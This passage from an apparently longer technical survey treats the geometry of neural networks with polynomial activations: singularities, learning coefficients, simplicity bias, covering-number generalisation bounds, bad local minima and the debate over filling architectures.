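Because of the Pythagorean identity, the neurons of the second hidden layer can receive any two of the polynomials x_1^2 + x_2^2, x_1^2 − x_2^2 and 2x_1 x_2. These are the only three choices up to rescaling and permutation, and the one without x_1^2 + x_2^2 requires complex weights. In each case, all neurons are active, none is redundant, and the Jacobian has its full rank of 8.

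The singularity appears only when we compare the weight settings. If the second hidden layer receives x_1^2 + x_2^2 and 2x_1 x_2, we can change 2x_1 x_2 to 2x_1 x_2 + ε(x_1^2 + x_2^2). To first order, this adds −4ε x_1 x_2 (x_1^2 + x_2^2) to the second output and leaves the first unchanged. If the layer instead receives x_1^2 + x_2^2 and x_1^2 − x_2^2, no small change in the weights has this effect. The tangent directions at the two settings together span at least 9 dimensions, so two eight-dimensional sheets cross at this function.

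Graziani extends the construction to networks with two consecutive squaring layers of equal width and verifies 19 architectures in exact arithmetic. Exceptional singularities can occur even with one hidden layer. The architecture (3,14,1) with r = 8 has one at a polynomial that has two different decompositions into 14 eighth powers.

He also proves that an exceptional singularity must have at least one of three causes. The rank may drop at weights that do not form a subnetwork, the function may come from several separate groups of weights, or the weights may go to infinity while the function converges. All his examples have the second cause. The construction with squares does not carry over to higher powers, because Fermat's Last Theorem for polynomials rules out the identity it needs. Graziani conjectures that, after simplifying trivial parts of the network such as consecutive linear layers,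 exceptional singularities disappear above some activation degree that depends on the widths. It is not known whether exceptional singularities are critically exposed.

### The learning coefficient

The Jacobian rank describes only first-order changes. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures how much of weight space produces functions close to a given one. Let K(w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true function and the function with weights w. For a network that predicts its outputs with Gaussian noise, K is proportional to the squared distance between the two functions. The volume of weights with K(w) < ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, where λ is the learning coefficient. If only one weight setting gives the true function and K grows quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of weights.

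The coefficient matters in Bayesian statistics, which averages over all weights instead of choosing one setting. The negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to n data points is, for large n,

n L_n + λ log n,

plus smaller terms, where L_n is the average loss of the true function. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for comparing models, uses half the number of parameters in place of λ.

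If the Jacobian has rank ρ at some weights, K grows quadratically in ρ independent directions, each of which contributes 1/2 to λ. If K is constant in the remaining directions, λ = ρ/2. Kohn and colleagues state this condition as the quadratic approximation of K being exact. If K grows in the remaining directions, but more slowly than quadratically, λ is larger than ρ/2. For example, a direction in which K grows like t^4 contributes 1/4.

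Both situations occur in (2,2,1) with r = 4. The table covers only the case where the first neuron is active and the network does not compute the zero function.

| Second neuron | Jacobian rank | Half the rank | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active and not redundant | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the outgoing weight is zero | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Redundant | 2 | 1 | 5/4 |
| All incoming weights zero | 2 | 1 | 5/4 |

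In the redundant case, when both neurons receive x_1, there are two quadratic directions and one in which the linear forms move apart, to x_1 + tx_2 and x_1 − tx_2 if the two output weights are equal. The coefficients of x_1^4 and x_1^3 x_2 then stay the same, and the coefficient of x_1^2 x_2^2 changes by an amount proportional to t^2. The squared error therefore grows like t^4 in this direction, so λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4.

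With 10,000 data points, the difference between 2 and 5/4 gives the weights around x_1^4 an advantage of a factor of about 10,000^(3/4) = 1,000 over the weights around a generic function that fits equally well. An average loss only 0.0007 higher per data point cancels this advantage.

### Exact learning coefficients

Calculating λ usually requires a resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates that is very hard to compute in general. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give the first algorithm that finds the exact value for any polynomial in two parameters. They apply it to networks that use the same 2 by 2 weight matrix in every layer, with rows

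(θ_1 + θ_2, θ_1^2) and (θ_1^2, θ_2^2).

At θ_1 = θ_2 = 0 the network computes the zero function. With one layer, K behaves like (θ_1 + θ_2)^2 + θ_1^4 + θ_2^4 up to constant factors. The algorithm plots the exponents of each monomial as a point in the plane, draws the lower boundary of their convex hull, and finds the point (δ, δ) where the diagonal meets it. In good coordinates, λ = 1/δ. In the original coordinates the diagonal meets the boundary at (1, 1), which would give λ = 1, but these coordinates are not good because the factor θ_1 + θ_2 is repeated. If we replace θ_2 with s = θ_1 + θ_2, the important terms are s^2 and θ_1^4, the diagonal meets the boundary at (4/3, 4/3), and λ = 3/4. Earlier versions of this method could go on changing coordinates forever, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove a limit on the number of changes needed.

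For large networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling along a random walk through weight space. Exact values let them check this method. These are the results for r = 2.

| Layers of weights | Exact value | Sampling estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

All the estimates are too low. They come from one choice of sampler settings, and the method is known to be sensitive to that choice, so better tuning might reduce the errors.

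All the exact values in the paper agree with the formula

λ = 3(r − 1) / (4(r^L − 1)).

This is because the outputs have degree m = 1 + r + ... + r^(L−1) in the entries of the weight matrix, and for this family of matrices K behaves like the m-th power of its one-layer version. Taking the m-th power divides the one-layer coefficient, 3/4, by m. With two or more layers, the Jacobian has rank 0 at the origin, so half the rank would be a poor estimate of λ.

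Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues conclude that effective complexity can decrease with depth. Their values describe weights near zero, where each additional layer shrinks an already small output, so we can't infer from them that deeper networks are simpler at other functions. Graziani gives an even smaller example in a second paper. The architecture (1,1,1) computes only multiples of x^r, so its function space is a line without singular points, but λ is 1/(2r) at the zero function and 1/2 at every other function.

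The main result of *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) is that some singular points leave the learning coefficient λ unchanged. At the exceptional singularity of (2,2,2,2), λ = 4, which is half the dimension and the same as at a generic function. A function's learning coefficient is the smallest value at any of its weight settings, and here the Jacobian has full rank at every setting, so λ is unaffected by the crossing of two sheets in function space.

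Let d be the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. If the rank drops to ρ at a weight setting where every neuron is in use and every matrix has maximal rank, then λ is at most (d + ρ)/4, because the ρ quadratic directions contribute 1/2 each and the remaining d − ρ contribute at most 1/4 each. Such drops cannot occur above the degree bound of Kohn and colleagues, so Graziani concludes that λ is d/2 there at every function outside the closure of the functions computed by smaller networks or with lower-rank matrices.

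### Does the geometry explain a bias towards simple functions?

For power activations of very high degree, the proofs show that the rank drops only at subnetworks, and that a lower learning coefficient can occur only at functions that smaller or lower-rank networks compute or approach. Bayesian averaging then favours some simple functions among those that fit the data equally well. Kohn and colleagues interpret their theorem as a mathematical reason why networks tend to converge to simple functions during training, but that conclusion also depends on facts about training that none of these theorems establishes.

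One gap is whether training reaches these weights. Subnetworks have measure zero, so random initial weights almost never form one. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a neuron whose weights are all zero keeps them at zero if σ(0) = 0 and r ≥ 2. Two different paths of the flow can't meet, so a network that starts with a non-zero neuron can't lose it completely in finite time and can only approach a subnetwork. Gradient noise may change this. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* cites 2023 work by Feng Chen and colleagues, which found that the noise of stochastic gradient descent draws training towards subnetworks. In that case, the pull comes from the noise together with the geometry.

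Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) study training more directly in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. In their theory, gradient descent moves from one saddle to the next and learns functions that need more and more hidden units. In linear networks, for example, the rank of the learned matrix rises step by step. Under this bias, training reaches simpler functions first but may still end at a complicated one.

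*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies deep ReLU networks that start training from small weights and must first escape a saddle at the origin. It proves that in the best escape direction, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so deeper layers are closer to rank one. The theorem does not cover training after this escape.

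Changing the optimiser provides a sharper test, because it leaves the parameter map and all its critical points unchanged. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient flow with an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that gives all singular directions of the gradient the same step size. In a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, gradient flow learns the components of the target one at a time, in order of decreasing singular value s. To learn each component it must escape a saddle, which takes time proportional to 1/s. The idealised Muon avoids the saddles and learns all components at the same speed. It finishes the smaller ones first, after a time proportional to √s, and the rank no longer increases step by step.

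Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that noise can restore sequential learning under Muon. If each update uses only a small batch of data, and the gradient is small compared with the resulting noise, Muon's average step becomes approximately proportional to the gradient, so the network again learns features one at a time. They derive this for deep linear models, where the same critical points can therefore accompany sequential or parallel learning, depending on the optimiser and the batch size.

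*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the literature uses inequivalent notions of simplicity, including low frequency and low sensitivity to input changes. The theorems on subnetworks concern only the number of neurons and, in some cases, the rank of the weight matrices. A function that needs only one neuron can still be very sensitive to its input, as x_1^r is when r is large and x_1 is greater than 1.

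To show that subnetworks cause the bias, researchers would have to prove that training with ordinary activations and initial weights approaches these subnetworks and stays near them long enough to affect the final function. They could also measure this by tracking the Jacobian rank or the learning coefficient during training and comparing optimisers on the same architecture. Such a bias would not always be useful. Training that ends at the local minimum in (2,2,1) gives one neuron's function with a loss of 1, although the same network can reach 0.48.

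## What dimension says about fitting and learning from data

Kileel and colleagues proposed dimension as a measure of expressiveness, meaning the functions that a network can compute exactly. People who train networks usually need only an approximation of the right function, and they have to learn it from a limited number of examples. Dimension also matters for approximation and learning, but less directly.

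### Universal approximation and exact fitting

The universal approximation theorems, which concern networks of unlimited size, exclude polynomial activations. A network with one hidden layer, activation x^r and no biases outputs a homogeneous polynomial of degree r, however many neurons it has. For r = 2, every such network satisfies f(2x) = 4f(x), so if the target is the constant 1, the network must miss it by at least 0.6 at x or at 2x. Polynomial networks with biases become universal approximators only if the degree can grow. Finkel and colleagues note that it can grow through the activation, and Marchetti and colleagues let it grow through the depth.

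Dimension, by contrast, can rank two networks of a given size. With r = 2, the architectures (2,1,3), (2,2,3) and (2,3,3) have dimensions 4, 8 and 9.

These numbers also limit how many examples a network can fit. Kileel and colleagues point out that each example imposes a linear condition on the coefficients. For (2,2,3), two examples specify six output values, and suitable weights produce any six. Three examples specify nine values, one more than the dimension, and the network generally cannot fit them because its 3 by 3 table of outputs, like its table of coefficients, always has determinant zero. On m inputs in general position, a single-output network of dimension m can fit every choice of labels in some set of positive volume. On m + 1 inputs, its outputs always satisfy a polynomial equation that random labels violate.

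The ranking is only useful within one ambient space. The architecture (3,3,3,3) has dimension 21 for both r = 2 and r = 3, yet the only function both networks can represent is the zero function.

### Equal dimension, different reach

The dimension of a function space does not determine how much of the ambient space lies near it. For example, in the square −1 ≤ x, y ≤ 1, the diagonal y = x and the graph of the Chebyshev polynomial T defined by T(cos θ) = cos(100θ) both have dimension 1, but their degrees are 1 and 100. The Chebyshev graph crosses the full height of the square as θ goes from one multiple of π/100 to the next. Every point of the square therefore has a point of this graph at the same height and at most π/100 ≈ 0.031 away, while only 4.4% of the square lies that close to the diagonal.

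Networks can differ in a similar way. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, compare (2,2,1) and (2,3,1) with r = 3. Both have dimension 4, but only the wider network computes every cubic in two variables. If the symmetric tensor of a cubic is drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the cubic has √3 real linear factors on average, by a classical formula. Since a cubic has either one or three, the share with three is (√3 − 1)/2, or about 37%. The narrower network can't compute these cubics or come arbitrarily close to them. The two networks have the same neurovariety, so neither its dimension nor its degree distinguishes them.

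### Covering numbers

The covering number Cov(ε) of a bounded set is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover it. An m-dimensional cube needs roughly (1/ε)^m balls, so log Cov(ε) grows like m log(1/ε). For a bounded piece of a variety of dimension m and degree deg, Marchetti and colleagues give the bound

log Cov(ε) = O(m log(deg/ε) + C),

where C depends on the dimension of the ambient space. The two curves fit this pattern. The diagonal has length 2.83 and needs about 1,400 balls of radius 0.001. The Chebyshev curve has length between 200 and 202 and needs about 100,000.

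As ε goes to zero, the log(1/ε) term outgrows the others, so only the dimension matters. At coarser accuracy, the degree can matter more. The four-layer convolutional network with filters of size 3 and r = 2 has dimension 9 and degree 10,321,920, so log(1/ε) exceeds log(deg) only when ε is below about one ten-millionth.

A covering also limits how many functions a network can approximate. If balls of radius ε cover the function space, balls of radius 2ε around the same centres cover everything within ε of it. In an ambient space of dimension A, the volume of each ball shrinks like ε^A while the number of balls grows like ε^(−m), so the volume of the region they cover shrinks at least as fast as ε^(A−m).

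*Covering Number of Real Algebraic Varieties and Beyond* (Zhang and Kileel, 2023) gives an example with a random 100 × 100 × 100 tensor whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers. The tensors of rank at most 30 form a set of dimension at most 9,000 in the million-dimensional space of tensors of this size. If the unspecified constants in the paper's bound equal 3, the probability that the random tensor lies within an angle of 30 degrees of a tensor in this set is below e^(−38,567).

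Their main theorem replaces the degree with a number K that is easier to bound. K is the largest number of separate pieces that a generic flat space of any dimension can cut out of the set. If the set has dimension m and lies in the cube [−1, 1]^A, then

log Cov(ε) ≤ m log(2m A^(3/2) / ε) + log(2K).

For the Chebyshev curve, m = 1 and A = 2, and K = 100 because a line meets the curve in at most 100 points. At ε = 0.001 the theorem's upper bound is 1.13 million balls, about eleven times as many as the curve needs. The logarithms of the two counts, 13.9 and 11.5, are much closer.

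The theorem helps most when the ambient space is huge. According to Zhang and Kileel, the best earlier general bound contained a term of order A log A, and theirs has m log A instead. The network (784,100,100,1) with r = 3, which could take the pixels of a 28 by 28 image as input, has 88,500 weights, and its output has about 3.2 × 10^20 coefficients. With the number of weights in place of m, the new term is about 4.2 million, while the old one is above 10^22. The theorem also doesn't require equations for the neurovariety, which are usually too hard to find for a network of this size, because a bound on the degree of the parameter map is enough to control K.

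### From coverings to sample sizes

Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, and pick one function before looking at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, its average loss on n random examples differs from its expected loss by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε^2). For a list of Cov(ε) functions, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most Cov(ε) times as large. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the averages are therefore accurate to within ε once

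n ≥ log(2 Cov(ε)/δ) / (2ε^2).

Every function the network can compute lies within ε of one on a finite list of Cov(ε) functions. If nearby functions have similar losses, a training loss that is reliable for every function on the list is also reliable for the whole function space. Since log Cov(ε) grows like m log(1/ε), where m is the dimension of the function space, the number of examples that suffices is roughly proportional to m.

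Massarenti and Mella also conclude that the data needed to avoid overfitting scales with the dimension rather than the number of weights. The difference can be large in linear networks. The architecture (10,10,3,10) has 160 weights and dimension 51, so at high accuracy a bound based on dimension requires about a third as many examples as one based on the number of weights. The difference hardly matters in fully connected networks with power activations, such as the image network above, which has 88,500 weights and dimension 88,300.

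Zhang and Kileel's own bounds for networks use the number of weights. They fix n training inputs and consider the list of outputs that each weight setting produces. If the activation is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most s, every entry of the list is a ratio of polynomials in the weights, and the covering theorem applies to the set of all such lists. Dudley's integral, which adds up √(log Cov(ε)) over all scales ε, then bounds the gap between training loss and expected loss. For a network with L layers and largest hidden width D, the gap is at most of order

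√( (number of weights and biases) × L × log(sD) / n ).

This bound needs no limit on the size of the weights or inputs, only on the outputs.

### The step to ReLU networks

Zhang and Kileel approximate a ReLU network by a rational network, since a ReLU network is not a ratio of polynomials. They assume bounded inputs and weights, so the values in every layer stay within a known range. On that range they replace each ReLU with a rational function, track how the errors build up from layer to layer, and cover the rational network.

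Rational functions suit this purpose much better than polynomials. D. J. Newman proved in 1964 that they can approximate |x| on [−1, 1] with an error of at most 3e^(−√s) at degree s, whereas the best polynomial error shrinks only like 1/s. The same rates apply to the ReLU function, which is (x + |x|)/2. The covering bound depends on the degree only through its logarithm, so high accuracy increases the bound very little.

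For a network with L layers of width d, the resulting gap is of order

dL √(log(dLω)) / √n,

where ω limits the sum of the absolute weights and bias entering each neuron. Under mild conditions this matches the best bound that Zhang and Kileel knew of for the same setting, although their method came from algebraic geometry and was not designed for ReLU.

These bounds are far from tight for networks of practical size. A ReLU network with widths (784,100,100,1) has 88,701 weights and biases. With 60,000 training examples, the size of the MNIST training set of handwritten digits, the factor √(88,701/60,000) is about 1.2. With the logarithmic terms and a constant of 1, the bound exceeds 5, although the gap cannot exceed 1 for a loss between 0 and 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take at least 250 million examples. Yet networks of about this size with ten outputs learn to classify MNIST digits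 with an error of a few per cent.

The covering theorem is sharp in a different sense, since its dependence on ε is the best possible as ε goes to zero. The bounds on the gap must also hold for every function the network can compute and every distribution of data, but training on real data seldom reaches the worst case. Learning coefficients, which describe complexity near one particular function, are an attempt to account for this.

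### Why a function space of zero volume has bad minima

Squared error and most other common losses are convex in the network's output. If the function space were also convex, every local minimum over it would be a global minimum. Kileel and colleagues show that a function space of zero volume is never convex.

If the function space is convex, it is the whole ambient space. Scaling the last layer multiplies the function by any real number, so the function space contains all multiples of its members. If it is also convex, it contains f + g whenever it contains f and g, because f + g is twice their average, and so it is a linear space. It also contains every function with a power (a · x)^R in one output and zeros in the others, where R = r^(L−1) is the degree of the output, and these functions span the ambient space.

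Kileel and colleagues also prove that whenever the closure of a set is not convex, some convex loss has arbitrarily bad local minima on it. In that case, the set contains two functions f and g with a gap on the straight line between them. A convex loss can be shaped like a narrow trough along this line, with a floor that slopes gently down from f to g. In the ambient space, descending along the floor leads from f to g. Inside the set, the gap blocks that path, and going around it means climbing the walls of the trough, so a local minimum remains on the side of f.

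The theorem only guarantees that such a loss exists. For example, linear networks with a narrow layer have function spaces of zero volume, yet squared error has no bad local minima on them. Squared error does have bad minima on the small network (2,1,1) with r = 2. Suppose the target is 2x_1^2 − x_2^2, and the error is the sum of the squared entries of the 2 by 2 symmetric matrix of the difference. The best approximation is 2x_1^2, with error 1, but −x_2^2, with error 4, is also a local minimum. Near it the output weight is negative, so the coefficient of x_1^2 can't become positive. This agrees with a formula of Arjevani and colleagues that gives the number of directions in which the error falls at each critical point of this problem.

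### How much width helps

If an architecture is filling, the Jacobian of the parameter map has full rank at generic weights. Arjevani and colleagues use this to test whether training has reached a global minimum. If the loss is smooth and convex in the function, and training stops at weights where the Jacobian has full rank, those weights are a global minimum, because a zero gradient with respect to the weights then implies a zero gradient with respect to the function. Any other stopping point is a critical point of the parameter map, where the Jacobian does not have full rank.

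For r = 2 and one output, they prove that d_0 hidden neurons are enough to rule out spurious valleys, which are regions from which every path to the global minimum goes uphill at some point. An earlier result required as many neurons as there are coefficients, which for 100 inputs means 5,050 neurons instead of 100.

Filling does not rule out spurious valleys, as networks with two inputs and one output show. If such a network has at least (r + 1)/2 hidden neurons, then from any point that is not a global minimum, some path leads to a lower loss without ever going uphill. But if it also has fewer than r hidden neurons, as in (2,2,1) with r = 3, some convex losses still have spurious valleys. In such a valley, the loss approaches its infimum only as the weights grow without bound.

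The proof of the escape result uses redundant neurons. If two neurons receive proportional inputs, one can shift all the output weight onto one of them without changing the function. The other neuron's input weights can then be changed freely, and giving it a small output weight of the right sign lowers the loss. This argument applies to the redundant local minimum of (2,2,1) with r = 4 from the previous section. Gradient descent alone does not escape, because the first part of the path is flat.

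Some bad minima remain at any width. Let r be even and let the target be positive everywhere except at the origin. If all first-layer weights are zero and all output weights are negative, then every nearby network computes a function that is never positive, so no small change lowers the loss.

Arjevani and colleagues show that gradient flow can also get trapped from a set of starting points with positive volume. Let a_i be the incoming weights of neuron i and w_i its output weight. Gradient flow keeps

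w_i^2 − |a_i|^2 / r

constant. If this quantity starts out positive, w_i can never pass through zero, so it keeps its sign. When all output weights are positive and the target is negative, the network never reaches the target. Such starts become rare as the width grows. If the signs are random, 20 neurons all start with positive output weights about once in a million draws.

### Counting critical points

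The Euclidean distance degree of a variety is the number of its critical points for a generic target. These are the smooth points, real or complex, where the squared distance to the target does not change to first order. An ellipse has Euclidean distance degree 4. All four critical points are real when the target is near the centre, but only two are real when it is far away.

Kubjas and colleagues define the learning degree of a network as the corresponding number for its training problem. They prove that it never exceeds the Euclidean distance degree for a generic inner product on the coefficients. For (2,2,k) with r = 2, this gives a learning degree of at most

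8k^2 − 12k + 3,

which is 39 for k = 3.

For ordinary squared error, the actual number of critical points is much smaller than the bound. With generic training data, the loss is, up to a constant, a weighted squared distance between two tables of coefficients, with the same weighting for every output. A change of basis turns this into the ordinary distance without changing the rank of any table. The neurovariety of (2,2,3) consists of the tables of rank at most 2, so the critical points are the three tables that keep two of the target's three singular components. There are also three critical points for every k above 3, while the bound grows with k^2.

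With a single output, the number of critical points can depend heavily on the distribution of the inputs. Arjevani and colleagues study one hidden neuron with r = 2 that learns a quadratic target. If the inputs are Gaussian, there are d_0 critical points apart from the zero function, one for each eigenvector of the target's matrix. For some other distributions with independent coordinates, there are (3^(d_0) − 1)/2 for a positive-volume set of diagonal targets. With ten inputs, the two numbers are 10 and 29,524.

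The larger number counts the patterns of zero, positive and negative incoming weights, up to an overall sign. With a diagonal target, the loss depends on the incoming weights only through their squares, so every choice of signs gives another critical point. The architecture and its dimension are the same in both cases, so the dimension alone doesn't determine the number of critical points. Results that assume Gaussian data may therefore make training look simpler than it is.

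### The dispute over filling

Kileel and colleagues expect architectures with a large function space to be easier to train, because a function space is convex only when it fills the ambient space. They also concede that non-filling architectures may capture patterns in data. Massarenti and Mella give this second point more weight, arguing that a filling network can fit essentially any polynomial of its degree, which weakens its inductive bias and makes it prone to fitting noise. They generally prefer non-filling networks for supervised learning with noisy data, and consider filling networks suitable when a task needs arbitrary polynomials.

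Both sides can be right, since one argument is about finding the best function in the space and the other is about how well that function predicts new data. With ten inputs and r = 3, the ambient space has dimension 220, while (10,2,1) has dimension 20. Least squares with p free parameters and n examples adds about p/n times the noise variance to the expected squared error. With 1,000 examples and noise variance 1, this is 0.22 for the whole space and roughly 0.02 for the small network. The small network therefore has the lower expected error if its best function is within about 0.2 of the true one in squared error, provided that training finds that function. With 100,000 examples, the threshold falls to 0.002.

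Filling the ambient space is impractical for large inputs, because the image network would need more than 10^20 weights. But Arjevani and colleagues note that the same notions apply to any network, including ReLU networks, if we consider only its predictions on a finite training set. The image network has dimension 88,300, so its possible predictions on 60,000 inputs in general position cover a set of positive volume. The worry about noise here is that the network can fit wrong labels. Standard image classifiers can fit completely random labels, yet they generalise well when trained on the true ones. Filling the space of predictions therefore doesn't imply poor generalisation, and the rule Massarenti and Mella propose is safest for small models without other regularisation.

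### The objection that nobody uses polynomial activations

Marchetti and colleagues answer the objection that polynomial activations are rare in practice by arguing that polynomials can approximate other activations. Their argument extends to function spaces. If the weights and inputs stay within fixed bounds, the values entering each activation are also bounded, and the function space of the polynomial network is close to that of the original network.

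This argument works for covering numbers, which change little when a set moves slightly, and Zhang and Kileel's bound for ReLU networks is an example. It does not work for dimension. Every point of the square is within 0.031 of the Chebyshev curve, yet the curve has dimension 1 and the square has dimension 2. Theorems on identifiability and singular points do not carry over by approximation either, and ReLU networks have symmetries that polynomial networks lack.

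Marchetti and colleagues also point out that some building blocks of working networks are already polynomial. One is lightning attention, whose dimension formula applies without approximation. But most transformers use softmax attention and surround it with non-polynomial layers.

People have also used networks with polynomial activations directly. Kubjas and colleagues list face detection, image generation, 3D shape recognition and the forecasting of trading signals among the applications, and warn that choosing the degree and avoiding overfitting require care. These applications show that such networks can be useful, but not whether their dimension predicts how well they perform.

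### Dimension as a design tool

Finkel and colleagues describe a case where a dimension count did guide a network's design. The network classifies the entanglement type of quantum states and combines power activations with LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. Because the network is shallow, its designers could use the Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem to choose layer widths for which the neurovariety has the expected dimension.

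This choice rules out hidden redundancy but does not guarantee better accuracy. For r above 2, the exceptional architectures lose only one dimension, which would be hard to detect in a test of accuracy. The rule matters more when r = 2, where (10,5,1) loses ten dimensions. A controlled test would compare architectures with the same number of weights but different dimensions on the same data.

Massarenti and Mella also recommend dimension as a target for pruning, the removal of weights from a network. This works well in linear networks. For example, removing the first hidden layer of (10,10,3,10) eliminates 100 weights without changing which functions the network can represent. In the image network with r = 3, however, only 200 of the 88,500 weights (0.2%) are redundant.

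Engineers can often remove far more than that from a trained network with little loss of accuracy, because the trained function does not need the network's full capacity on the data that matters. The dimension measures the full capacity without reference to any data, so it can't show how much of that capacity a particular task will use.
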